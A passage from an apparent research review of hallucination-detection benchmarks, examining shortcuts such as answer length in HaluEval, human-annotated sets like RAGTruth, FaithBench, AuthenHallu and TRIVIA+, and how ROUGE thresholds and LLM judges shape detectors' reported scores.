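Their most direct evidence is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when they replaced the ready-made answers with newly generated ones. This fits the idea that DRIFT had been exploiting the ready-made texts, although new answers also need new labels and contain different errors, which may be harder to detect.

### Problems with the PARALLAX results

HaluEval's standard test shows one answer at a time, and only its sample-contrast experiment added the right answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, however, say that HaluEval puts the right and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. If the PARALLAX prompts contained both answers, as one of the paper's diagrams suggests, part of the problem comes from the paper's own set-up rather than from HaluEval.

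The word-similarity baseline also uses the right answer, which a detector would not normally have. If every word has equal weight, "U.S. Highway 70" shares two of its three words with "U.S. Highway 60" and has a similarity of 2/3, while the right answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. Comparing answers in this way would separate right from wrong on almost any dataset, however well the false answers were written. The formula does not specify how the baseline scores the right answers, and the baseline's much lower result on TruthfulQA suggests that the actual procedure was more complicated. Either way, an AUROC of 0.98 does not show that a false answer can be recognised without the right answer for comparison, whereas Turner and Kurzeja's length rule does, because it uses only the answer being judged.

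A better control would be a classifier trained on the same labels as the probes but given only the length or wording of each answer. None of the 22 detectors is a classifier of this kind. If one matched DRIFT, there would be no reason to think that the activations added anything.

The full results also don't support the claim that most detectors "collapse" once the flaw is removed. On HaluEval, with the flaw still present, 15 of the 22 already scored between 0.43 and 0.58. Only six scored above 0.85. Five of those were Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own designs, and the sixth, HaMI, was the only one of the 14 detectors based on earlier work that did well. The experiment shows that some detectors can exploit HaluEval, but not that this explains the high scores in earlier papers.

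Some of the low scores on HaluEval result from the design of the test. INSIDE measures how uncertain a model is about a question. HaluEval supplies one right and one false answer to each question, so INSIDE gives both the same score, and its AUROC must be about 0.5. This result doesn't measure how well INSIDE would detect the model's own errors.

SAPLMA's score of 0.54 is harder to explain. It learns from labelled examples, yet it did far worse than a length rule. A simplified version of DRIFT, trained on activations from similar layers, reached 0.95. The main difference is that the simplified DRIFT averages activations over the whole answer, while SAPLMA uses only those from the last word or word fragment. The paper reports no test of whether this explains the gap.

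### How free of shortcuts is HaluBench?

The positive results for DRIFT and SAPLMA depend on HaluBench being free of such flaws. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state in a diagram that the word-similarity baseline performs at chance on HaluBench and RAGTruth. But in their main results, its AUROC on HaluBench is 0.77, higher than on TruthfulQA (0.69) or the medical questions (0.71), and they report no value for RAGTruth.

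Another result suggests that HaluBench resembles HaluEval. After training on HaluEval, DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench but only 0.51 on RAGTruth. The paper describes the HaluBench result as transfer between datasets of the same kind, although it had classified HaluEval and HaluBench as opposites. Some of HaluBench's false answers may therefore have the same telltale features as HaluEval's.

There is also some evidence that the probes detect more than surface features. On HaluBench, a probe on a layer a fifth of the way through Llama 3.3 scored 0.74, while one on a layer near the end scored 0.90. A simple clue such as length should be available in the early layers, so the later ones may contain information more relevant to whether an answer is true. But later layers could also make subtler features of the wording easier to detect.

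RAGTruth and HaluBench both came out before Llama 3.3, so other models or people must have written the labelled answers. The experiment therefore tests whether probes can detect hallucinations from Llama's activations as it reads someone else's text, and the results may not apply to a model that is writing its own answer. This difference doesn't explain the low scores on RAGTruth, because the probes did well on HaluBench, whose answers Llama didn't write either.

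The paper's figures are inconsistent. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of confidence intervals and 0.64 in the comparison of training sets. If 0.64 is correct, the AUROC falls only from 0.64 to 0.62 with fresh answers. The paper also gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all detectors on RAGTruth, but its main results include one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. Its exact numbers need confirmation, and Turner and Kurzeja's simpler result is better evidence that HaluEval has a shortcut.

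### Using the questions without the answers

Researchers have continued to use the original HaluEval. In April 2025, three months after Turner's warning, Deniz and colleagues published HaluEval scores for four leading models on their aiXamine platform.

| Method | Average accuracy on HaluEval |
|---|---|
| Length rule | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 75.0% |
| Grok 3 | 71.3% |
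| GPT-4o | 70.1% |

The length rule's average is the same whether or not the figures for dialogue and summaries are swapped, and it is higher than the 78.3% that the platform later reported for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models could not choose a cut-off from the labels, so the comparison does not show that counting characters is a better way to find false statements. However, a future model could improve its score by several points just by using the length of the answers.

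HaluEval makes up a fifth of the platform's overall hallucination score. Another fifth comes from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the other test Turner criticised.

An alternative is to keep HaluEval's questions but replace its ready-made answers, as Deng and colleagues did to test CHORD, their detector for unfamiliar models. They gave eight models HaluEval's passages and questions and told them to answer strictly from the passage. GPT-4o then compared each new answer with HaluEval's right answer and with its hallucinated one, which served as an example of a known mistake. Answers that admitted ignorance did not count as hallucinations.

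This removes the main cause of the length gap, because the same model now writes both the right and the false answers from the same instructions. A detector can no longer succeed by recognising where an answer came from. Deng and colleagues also kept questions that had appeared in training out of the test data, so a detector couldn't benefit from remembering them.

Fresh answers also allow tests of detectors that measure a model's uncertainty. Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B, and two of their methods are similar enough to compare roughly. INSIDE's measure had an AUROC of 0.50 on the ready-made answers in PARALLAX and 0.71 on fresh ones in Deng and colleagues' tests. The average probability of an answer's words scored 0.49 and 0.67. Semantic entropy scored 0.74 on the fresh answers, and CHORD scored 0.84 after training on models from other families. These figures are well below the near-perfect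 scores on the original answers, but they measure how well a detector finds errors that the model itself made.

One drawback of the method is that every new model needs its own set of labels, which now depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Models also make different mistakes, so errors may be harder to detect in one model's answers than in another's. Length can still predict errors, since an answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. Unlike the length gap in HaluEval, that relationship would also exist in ordinary use, but a detector should still have to do better than a length rule on the same answers.

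## 2023 to 2026: test sets built from natural answers

Deng and colleagues obtained natural hallucinations by replacing HaluEval's ready-made answers with new ones, but they left the labelling to GPT-4o. Other researchers have paid annotators to look for hallucinations, either in models' responses to ordinary tasks or in existing user conversations.

The better the model, the more answers annotators must check to find hallucinated ones. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' corpus of RAG answers, annotators found hallucinations in only 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers to questions. At that rate, a team would have to check more than 20,000 answers to find 1,000 hallucinated ones. Researchers therefore include weaker models or select cases where errors are more likely, and both choices affect detectors' scores.

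### Checking ordinary answers by hand

The inputs for RAGTruth's three tasks are 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages, from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches; 1,033 records of restaurants and bars from the review site Yelp; and 943 news articles. Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) responded to every input, producing 17,790 responses.

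The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. Two of them read each response and marked every span that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time. If each flagged about 43% of responses, the same share as in the final labels, kappa would be about 0.83.

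A response counts as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span, even if the error is small. In one example, the question asked how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the source passage, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures".

By this rule, 29.1% of the answers to questions and about 30% of the news summaries are hallucinated. The share for business descriptions is much higher, at 68.6%, partly because the annotators marked a hallucination whenever the model treated a blank field in the record as "no".

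Niu and colleagues tested detectors on the responses to 450 of the inputs and used the rest to fine-tune a detector based on Llama 2 13B.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 49.7% | 71.9% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly every hallucinated response, but more than half of the responses it flagged contained no hallucination. Niu and colleagues also asked it to mark the hallucinated text, and only 18.4% of what it marked overlapped with the annotators' spans, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned model. A detector can therefore flag a bad answer because of a harmless phrase and still get full credit from an answer-level score.

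Niu and colleagues used the fine-tuned model to reduce hallucinations by having it choose between responses by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to the same input. Choosing at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%. Accepting only responses in which the model found no hallucinations lowered the rate to 19.3%, but the model rejected both responses for 122 of the 450 inputs.

### Errors that annotators missed

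Annotators can agree because they overlooked the same error. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, a second annotation of 408 of RAGTruth's answers and summaries that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for almost the whole test set. They had a language model judge 2,675 responses, and two team members reviewed the 1,546 where its judgement differed from the original annotation. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original annotators.

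Oversight alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold increase in marked spans. The new annotators may have applied a stricter standard or divided the text differently. Still, some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent false alarms were probably real errors that the first annotators had missed, so its true precision may have been higher than 46.9%.

### Selecting the difficult cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels only difficult summaries, so that annotators would not waste time on answers that any detector could judge. The summaries came from a set that Vectara, the company behind the HHEM detector, had collected for its leaderboard of models. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The detectors were HHEM, TrueTeacher, a separate entailment model, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. Bao and colleagues kept a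 passage only if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. After they removed passages with faults such as stray captions and advertisements, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained.

Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. Two or three annotators labelled each summary independently and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Afterwards, agreement on separating sound summaries from clearly bad ones was 0.749 by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa.

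The annotators could label a hallucination "unwanted", "benign" (unsupported by the passage but true or reasonable) or "questionable" (open to dispute). Each summary takes the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it. Averaged over the ten models, the share of summaries counted as hallucinated rises from 57% when only unwanted content counts to 67% when questionable content is included and 77% when benign content is too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises from 48% to 83% because it often added benign details.

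Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable content when they tested detectors. The best detector, which uses GPT-4o to check each claim separately, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Most of the others scored between 50% and 60%, and guessing would score 50%.

Selecting cases by disagreement lowers scores even when the detectors are good. Suppose two detectors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 18% of summaries, and each time exactly one of them is right. On a test set of only these summaries, their average accuracy is 50%. FaithBench's rule is looser, since it uses five detectors and includes some undisputed summaries, but it also lowers scores.

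This effect applies directly only to the detectors used in the selection. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of detectors on FaithBench and on RAGTruth's summaries, leaving out benign and questionable cases. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Part of the selection? | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
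|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 62.5% |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 61.6% | 53.3% |
| o3-mini | No | 83.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 81.3% | 58.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | No | 79.4% | 55.7% |

The detectors that were not used to select the summaries lost 20 percentage points or more, about as much as GPT-4o. The selected summaries therefore seem hard for detectors in general, although the two sets also differ in their passages, models and annotators. FaithBench is useful for comparing detectors on hard cases, but its scores greatly understate how often detectors are right on ordinary summaries.

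The low scores don't mean the labels are arbitrary. Tamber and colleagues showed a judge the other nine summaries of the same passage, with the annotators' marks and labels, before it judged the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The examples presumably showed both the common mistakes for that passage and the annotators' standards. The method works only for passages people have already annotated.

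### Questions from real users

RAGTruth and FaithBench contain natural answers, but researchers chose the inputs. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a test set in which the questions are natural too. They come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots from April to August 2023.

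They kept only safe English conversations with exactly two questions and two responses, and removed those with very short or long questions or with redacted names. This left about 48,000. They grouped the questions by topic, discarded the groups about stories and code because such responses are hard to judge, and took the most typical conversations from each remaining group, for a total of 400 conversations with 800 responses. The exchanges are real, but they underrepresent unusual requests and exclude long conversations and programming.

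Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.591, and one of them labelled the other 200. They found hallucinations in 251 responses, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates. In one conversation, a user asked for the price of a bat that costs $0.20 less than a ball, when the two together cost $1.20. After several lines of faulty algebra, the chatbot answered -$0.50.

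These conversations usually have no source text, so most labels concern factual correctness. But 85 of the 251 hallucinations are "input-conflicting", meaning the response does not fit the request. For example, a user asked how to make amphetamine, and the chatbot described the drug's effects instead. The annotators labelled this a hallucination, although such a response may contain nothing false. A detector that looks only for false statements would lose points on such cases.

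Ren and colleagues tested six open models as judges. Qwen3-32B had the best F1, 63.9%, with 63.3% precision and 64.5% recall. Letting it read the first exchange before judging the second response raised its F1 only to 64.3%. Flagging every response would give an F1 of 47.8%. Three of the other models scored only slightly higher, at 51% to 52%, and Mistral 7B scored lower, at 38.5%. Majority votes among several models did not beat Qwen3-32B alone, which suggests that the models often made the same mistakes.

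### Annotating answers about long documents

In RAGTruth, the passages for each question average about 1,300 characters in total and never exceed 2,800. Models now routinely work from much longer documents, which are also much harder for people to check. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+ to include such documents. Its source texts average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000, although half are under 2,800.

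The questions and texts come from five existing datasets, which cover subjects such as trivia, web searches and medical research on COVID-19. Chen and colleagues put the questions to a large commercial model from 2024, which they could not name for legal reasons. To find likely errors, they kept the questions where the model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. They then gave the same questions to two open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

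Eighteen trained annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported by the text, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary, which covers remarks that don't bear on the question. Individually they were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected several votes:

1. In the first round, which covered a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more voted. If fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two voted.
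2. Before the second round, Chen and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of votes, and dropped the least reliable. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each sample.

If three annotators are each right 77% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, their majority is right about 87% of the time. A majority vote helps less if a confusing document misleads all three in the same way. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, slightly less than the 92% expected if their errors were independent. Fleiss' kappa on samples with three independent votes was 0.46, the lowest of the agreement figures for these four test sets.

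An answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences. In a worked example, the source says that the Battle of Gettysburg had the most casualties of the American Civil War, but gives no number. The first and third of the answer's three sentences are supported, but the second says that there were over 50,000 casualties. The annotators label that sentence "not mentioned", so the whole answer counts as unfaithful, even though the number is a common estimate.

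This rule also magnifies annotators' mistakes, since one wrongly flagged sentence is enough to mislabel a faithful answer. The final set has 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 (35%) are labelled unfaithful.

### The same detectors on prompted and natural hallucinations

Chen and colleagues ran several detectors on TRIVIA+ and on the question-answering parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth. One was Mistral 7B, fine-tuned separately on training examples from each set. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an LLM judge and given detailed instructions but no training examples. Both received the source text.

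| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector, F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge, F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuned detector, AUROC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| LLM judge, AUROC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that natural hallucinations are much harder to detect. The evidence is strong for the fine-tuned detector, whose AUROC also falls. On HaluEval, that detector could have relied on the length shortcut.

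The judge shows a different pattern, with a much lower F1 on RAGTruth than on HaluEval but a slightly higher AUROC. Its F1 is lower mainly because a smaller share of RAGTruth's answers are hallucinated. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with 29% of RAGTruth's answers to questions. In the part of RAGTruth that Chen and colleagues used for testing, the share was apparently about 18%, the only level consistent with their precision, recall and accuracy figures. The judge caught 86% of the hallucinated answers there and wrongly flagged about 21% of the sound ones. With the same error rates on a set where half of the answers are hallucinated, its F1 would be 0.83, about the same as on HaluEval.

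The same calculation for TRIVIA+ gives the judge an F1 of 0.78. The fine-tuned detector would score 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+, still far below 0.996. So the shift from prompted to natural hallucinations greatly reduced the fine-tuned detector's performance but made little difference to the judge, which had not learned from examples. HaluEval's faulty labels may also have lowered the judge's score there, in which case the comparison understates how much easier prompted errors are to detect.

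Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned detector's threshold to give the highest F1 on the test data. This slightly favours the detector, because the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts and had no threshold to adjust.

Natural test sets also differ from one another. When Chen and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its AUROC was 0.59 on RAGTruth and 0.80 on TRIVIA+, both natural sets, compared with 0.91 on HaluEval.

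### Do long documents make detection harder?

Chen and colleagues report that every detector did much worse on TRIVIA+ when the source text had more than 5,000 characters. But the base rate also falls as the texts get longer.

| Length of source text (characters) | Share hallucinated | LLM judge, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 40.0% | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 36.6% | 0.722 | 0.702 |
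| Over 5,000 | 27.8% | 0.621 | 0.504 |

If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate were the same at every length, its F1 would be about 0.73 at a base rate of 40% and 0.64 at 27.8%. The table shows the same drop of 0.09, so there is no clear evidence that long texts are harder for the judge. The change in base rate would also lower the fine-tuned detector's F1 by about 0.09, but its F1 fell by 0.22. Part of the remaining drop may come from its training, since Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of the training examples. All of these estimates are rough because the test data contains only about 200 answers based on long texts.

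Some detectors that use a model's internal calculations can run out of memory on long texts. ReDeEP, which uses a model's attention to its source, did so on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers, even on a graphics card with 95 gigabytes of memory.

### Weaknesses of natural test sets

Selection can leave out whole kinds of error. In TRIVIA+, the ROUGE filter favours answers that share almost no words with the reference. A wrong answer that differs from the right one by a single digit, such as "U.S. Highway 70", would score well above 0.1 and be excluded. Chen and colleagues checked for bias and found that AUROC differed by only about 0.05 between answers with lower and higher ROUGE scores. Both groups scored below 0.1, so the check did not test the answers that the filter excluded.

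Natural answers can contain shortcuts too. In RAGTruth, the two OpenAI models hallucinated in 6% of their answers to questions and the four open models in 41%. A rule that flags every answer by an open model would catch 93% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 56% of the sound ones. Its AUROC would be 0.69, higher than the 0.59 SelfCheckGPT scores on the test set. Detectors are not normally given the name of the model that wrote an answer, but one trained on RAGTruth could learn to recognise the models' styles. A fairer test would also report results for each model separately.

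Shortcuts of this kind did not help every detector, since the probes in PARALLAX scored near chance on RAGTruth. But the fine-tuned detector reached an AUROC of 0.87 on RAGTruth's questions, so the labels can be predicted well above chance.

Natural test sets also go out of date. All of RAGTruth's original responses come from models released in 2023, and AuthenHallu's conversations are from the same year. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on a RAG detector, partly addresses this by adding Llama 3 8B answers that other researchers had annotated. RAGTruth is still in use, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports answer-level results on it. As with the older summarisers in AggreFact, a detector that scores well on these models' mistakes may not do as well on those of current models.

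### What prompted hallucinations are still good for

HaluEval has 30,000 pairs of texts, while FaithBench and AuthenHallu have fewer than 1,000 outputs each. Researchers can also produce a new prompted set in days when a better model comes out, without waiting for that model to make enough mistakes.

The other advantage of inserting errors is that the people building the test set can know exactly where each error is. If someone changes "Highway 60" to "Highway 70" in a correct answer and leaves the rest alone, a working detector should change its verdict, and only the number can be the reason. Two natural answers to the same question usually differ in length, style and several claims at once. People searching natural answers for errors also miss many of them, as the second annotation of RAGTruth showed. This advantage depends on keeping the change small and checking that it makes the answer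 false. HaluEval's instructions to ChatGPT guaranteed neither.

Artificial errors can also help train detectors for natural ones. Tamber and colleagues tested a version of MiniCheck trained on data generated by GPT-4. It reached a balanced accuracy of 70.5% on RAGTruth's summaries when it checked each claim separately. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 67.7%, even though its training data included RAGTruth's own training set. The difference may be due to size, since this version of MiniCheck has 355 million parameters and HHEM has 110 million.

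## Who or what supplies the labels: word overlap, LLM judges and people, 2024 to 2026

People read and labelled the answers in RAGTruth, FaithBench, AuthenHallu and TRIVIA+. Researchers who test detectors on open questions, where the model has no source text, usually follow a cheaper recipe:

1. They take a dataset of questions with short reference answers, such as TriviaQA.
2. A language model answers each question.
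3. An automatic rule compares each answer with the reference and labels it hallucinated or not.
4. The researchers measure how well a detector's scores predict these labels, usually by AUROC.

The detector does not receive the reference answer, which only the rule in step 3 uses. The researchers treat the rule's labels as the truth. If the rule wrongly labels long answers as hallucinated, for example, a detector that responds to length will get a high score without finding any false statements.

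### Word overlap as the truth

The most common rule has been a threshold on ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common. Valjakka and colleagues list the rules behind several well-known detectors. INSIDE counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5, while Semantic Density, another detector, used a threshold of 0.3. For semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the reference.

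A ROUGE threshold works badly when the reference is short. Suppose the reference has k words and an answer of n words contains all of them in order. Recall is 1 and precision is k/n, so the F1 version of the score is

2k/(n + k).

With a one-word reference, this score is 2/(n + 1) for an n-word answer that contains the reference word, so it falls below 0.3 once the answer has six words. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, which replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so this 12-word answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as hallucinated. The shorter answer "It was in 1813" would score 0.4 and count as correct at a threshold of 0.3 but hallucinated at 0.5.

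A false answer that differs from the reference by one word can also pass. In another of their examples, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", above the 0.3 threshold.

### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

Janiak and colleagues tested how much the choice of labelling rule affects detectors' scores. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD, and prompted both models to be as brief as possible. They labelled every answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and classified the model's answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

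Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% when ROUGE was used to label its answers and 39.0% when the judge labelled the same answers. Llama's two scores were much closer, at 28.1% and 29.2%, when the prompt included five examples of very short answers.

The table shows AUROC values on NQ-Open without such examples. Perplexity measures how low a probability a model assigned to the words of its own answer. Eigenscore is the measure used in INSIDE, and eRank measures how widely a model's activations spread.

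| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge's labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

Answer length was the best detector for both models with ROUGE labels, while semantic entropy was the best with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy's performance also dropped less than that of most other detectors when the labels changed.

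The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as a share of the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. But semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama on TriviaQA rose with the judge's labels, from 0.769 to 0.832.

Perplexity may have reached its AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral by flagging the answers to which Mistral assigned the highest probability, the opposite of what the detector is meant to do. Janiak and colleagues report that Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, and ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinated. None of the more than 200 AUROC values in the paper's full results is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers reversed any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round.

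Other similarity scores would not solve the problem. Janiak and colleagues compared five of them, including BERTScore and SummaC, with the judge's labels. When the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE agreed best with the judge on both Llama's answers (AUROC 0.88) and Mistral's (0.83).

### Checking both rules against people

To see which labels were more accurate, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. ROUGE and the LLM judge each caught 95.7% of the hallucinated answers. But only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were hallucinated, compared with 73.6% for the judge. The paper gives "agreement" with people as 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge.

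These figures appear to be Cohen's kappas. They match a sample in which people found 70 hallucinated answers, ROUGE and the judge each flagged 67 of them, and ROUGE also flagged 100 sound answers while the judge flagged 24. ROUGE would then have agreed with people on 48.5% of the answers, and the judge on 86.5%.

The researchers deliberately favoured answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the value of 0.142 is not a general measure of ROUGE's accuracy. ROUGE would probably have done better on a random sample. The two methods must still have agreed on some of the 200 answers, since both caught nearly all the hallucinated ones. About a quarter of the judge's own flags were wrong.

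### Length as an artefact and as a real signal

Length predicts ROUGE labels so well because the ROUGE-L formula gives a long answer a low score even if everything in it is true. This also benefits detectors whose scores rise with length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

Janiak and colleagues showed the same effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no new claims. After four repetitions, one detector's AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. They do not name the detector, but the starting value matches perplexity's.

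Length is still somewhat predictive when the labels don't come from ROUGE. The next table shows AUROC computed with the judge's labels and averaged over the three datasets. The prompt included five examples to encourage short answers.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
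| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For each model, at least one measure of length did better than Eigenscore, which requires access to the model's activations. Semantic entropy was better than length on average for both models, so the paper's claim that length can match or exceed it holds only on individual datasets, such as SQuAD for Mistral. The abstract states more generally that length can rival complex methods.

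Longer answers might really contain more errors for several reasons, the simplest being that they make more claims. Janiak and colleagues also varied the prompt to test whether asking for longer answers causes errors. Accuracy was 69.7% when they asked for the briefest possible answer, 63.4% when they gave no instruction about length and 60.4% when they asked for a detailed answer. In a separate experiment, they made the questions vague, and accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4% while the answers became longer. A long answer can therefore also be a sign of a difficult question, and shortening it would not then make it true.

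Part of the fall in accuracy with longer answers may come from the judge. Valjakka and colleagues found that their three best judges disagreed with a human annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. Janiak and colleagues used a different judge, but it may have had the same difficulty. Testing a detector on answers of similar length, with labels from people, would show whether it measures anything besides length.

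### Two rules for the same answer

When a language model replaces ROUGE, someone still has to decide what it should check for. Valjakka and colleagues define two rules. Let R be the reference, a the answer and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means the reference provides enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means the reference contradicts it.

The faithfulness rule labels an answer hallucinated if the reference fails to support any claim in it:

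y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains some claim c such that R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise.

The correctness rule requires a contradiction or a specific false detail:

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains some claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific, verifiable and false, and 0 otherwise.

Asked when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, a model might answer "In 2019. Merck makes the vaccine." If the reference is "2019", it supports the date but neither supports nor contradicts the claim about Merck. The faithfulness rule therefore gives the answer a 1, while the correctness rule gives it a 0 because the claim about Merck is true.

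Both rules give a 0 to a bare "In 2019." and a 1 to an answer with the wrong year or manufacturer. They disagree about true additions such as this one, which are common because chat models tend to elaborate. Neither rule penalises "I am not sure", which makes no claim about the vaccine, but under Janiak and colleagues' labelling it would count as hallucinated. In their results, Llama refused to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when its prompt contained examples, so a detector could gain credit just by recognising refusals.

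### Nine hundred answers and seven judges

Valjakka and colleagues tested how far automatic labels differ from those given by the correctness rule. They had Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B answer the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers by the correctness rule, looking up details that the reference didn't settle, and found that 401 contained hallucinations.

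They first tried an entailment model, with the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. This method applies the faithfulness rule almost literally, and it flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.05 or less for each of the three models.

ROUGE-L agreed better with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48, but only when researchers chose the threshold that best fitted those labels. That threshold was between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. At these low thresholds, ROUGE's errors were mostly missed hallucinations rather than sound answers wrongly flagged, so which error is more common depends on the threshold.

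They then tested seven LLM judges with two main prompts. The first stated the faithfulness rule and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The second stated the correctness rule, explained that information missing from the reference is not the same as information the reference contradicts, and gave a series of questions for reaching a verdict. The table shows the results for Mistral's 300 answers, of which 153 were hallucinated and 147 sound.

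| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses | Kappa, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
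| Llama 3 8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, which makes its labels almost useless as a measure of correctness. But it may have been following its instructions well, since nearly every answer contained something that a short reference did not mention, and the prompt told the judge to count that as hallucination. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels with both prompts, so it probably accepted many true additions even when told to flag them. The human labels all follow the correctness rule, so they can't show which model applied the faithfulness rule better.

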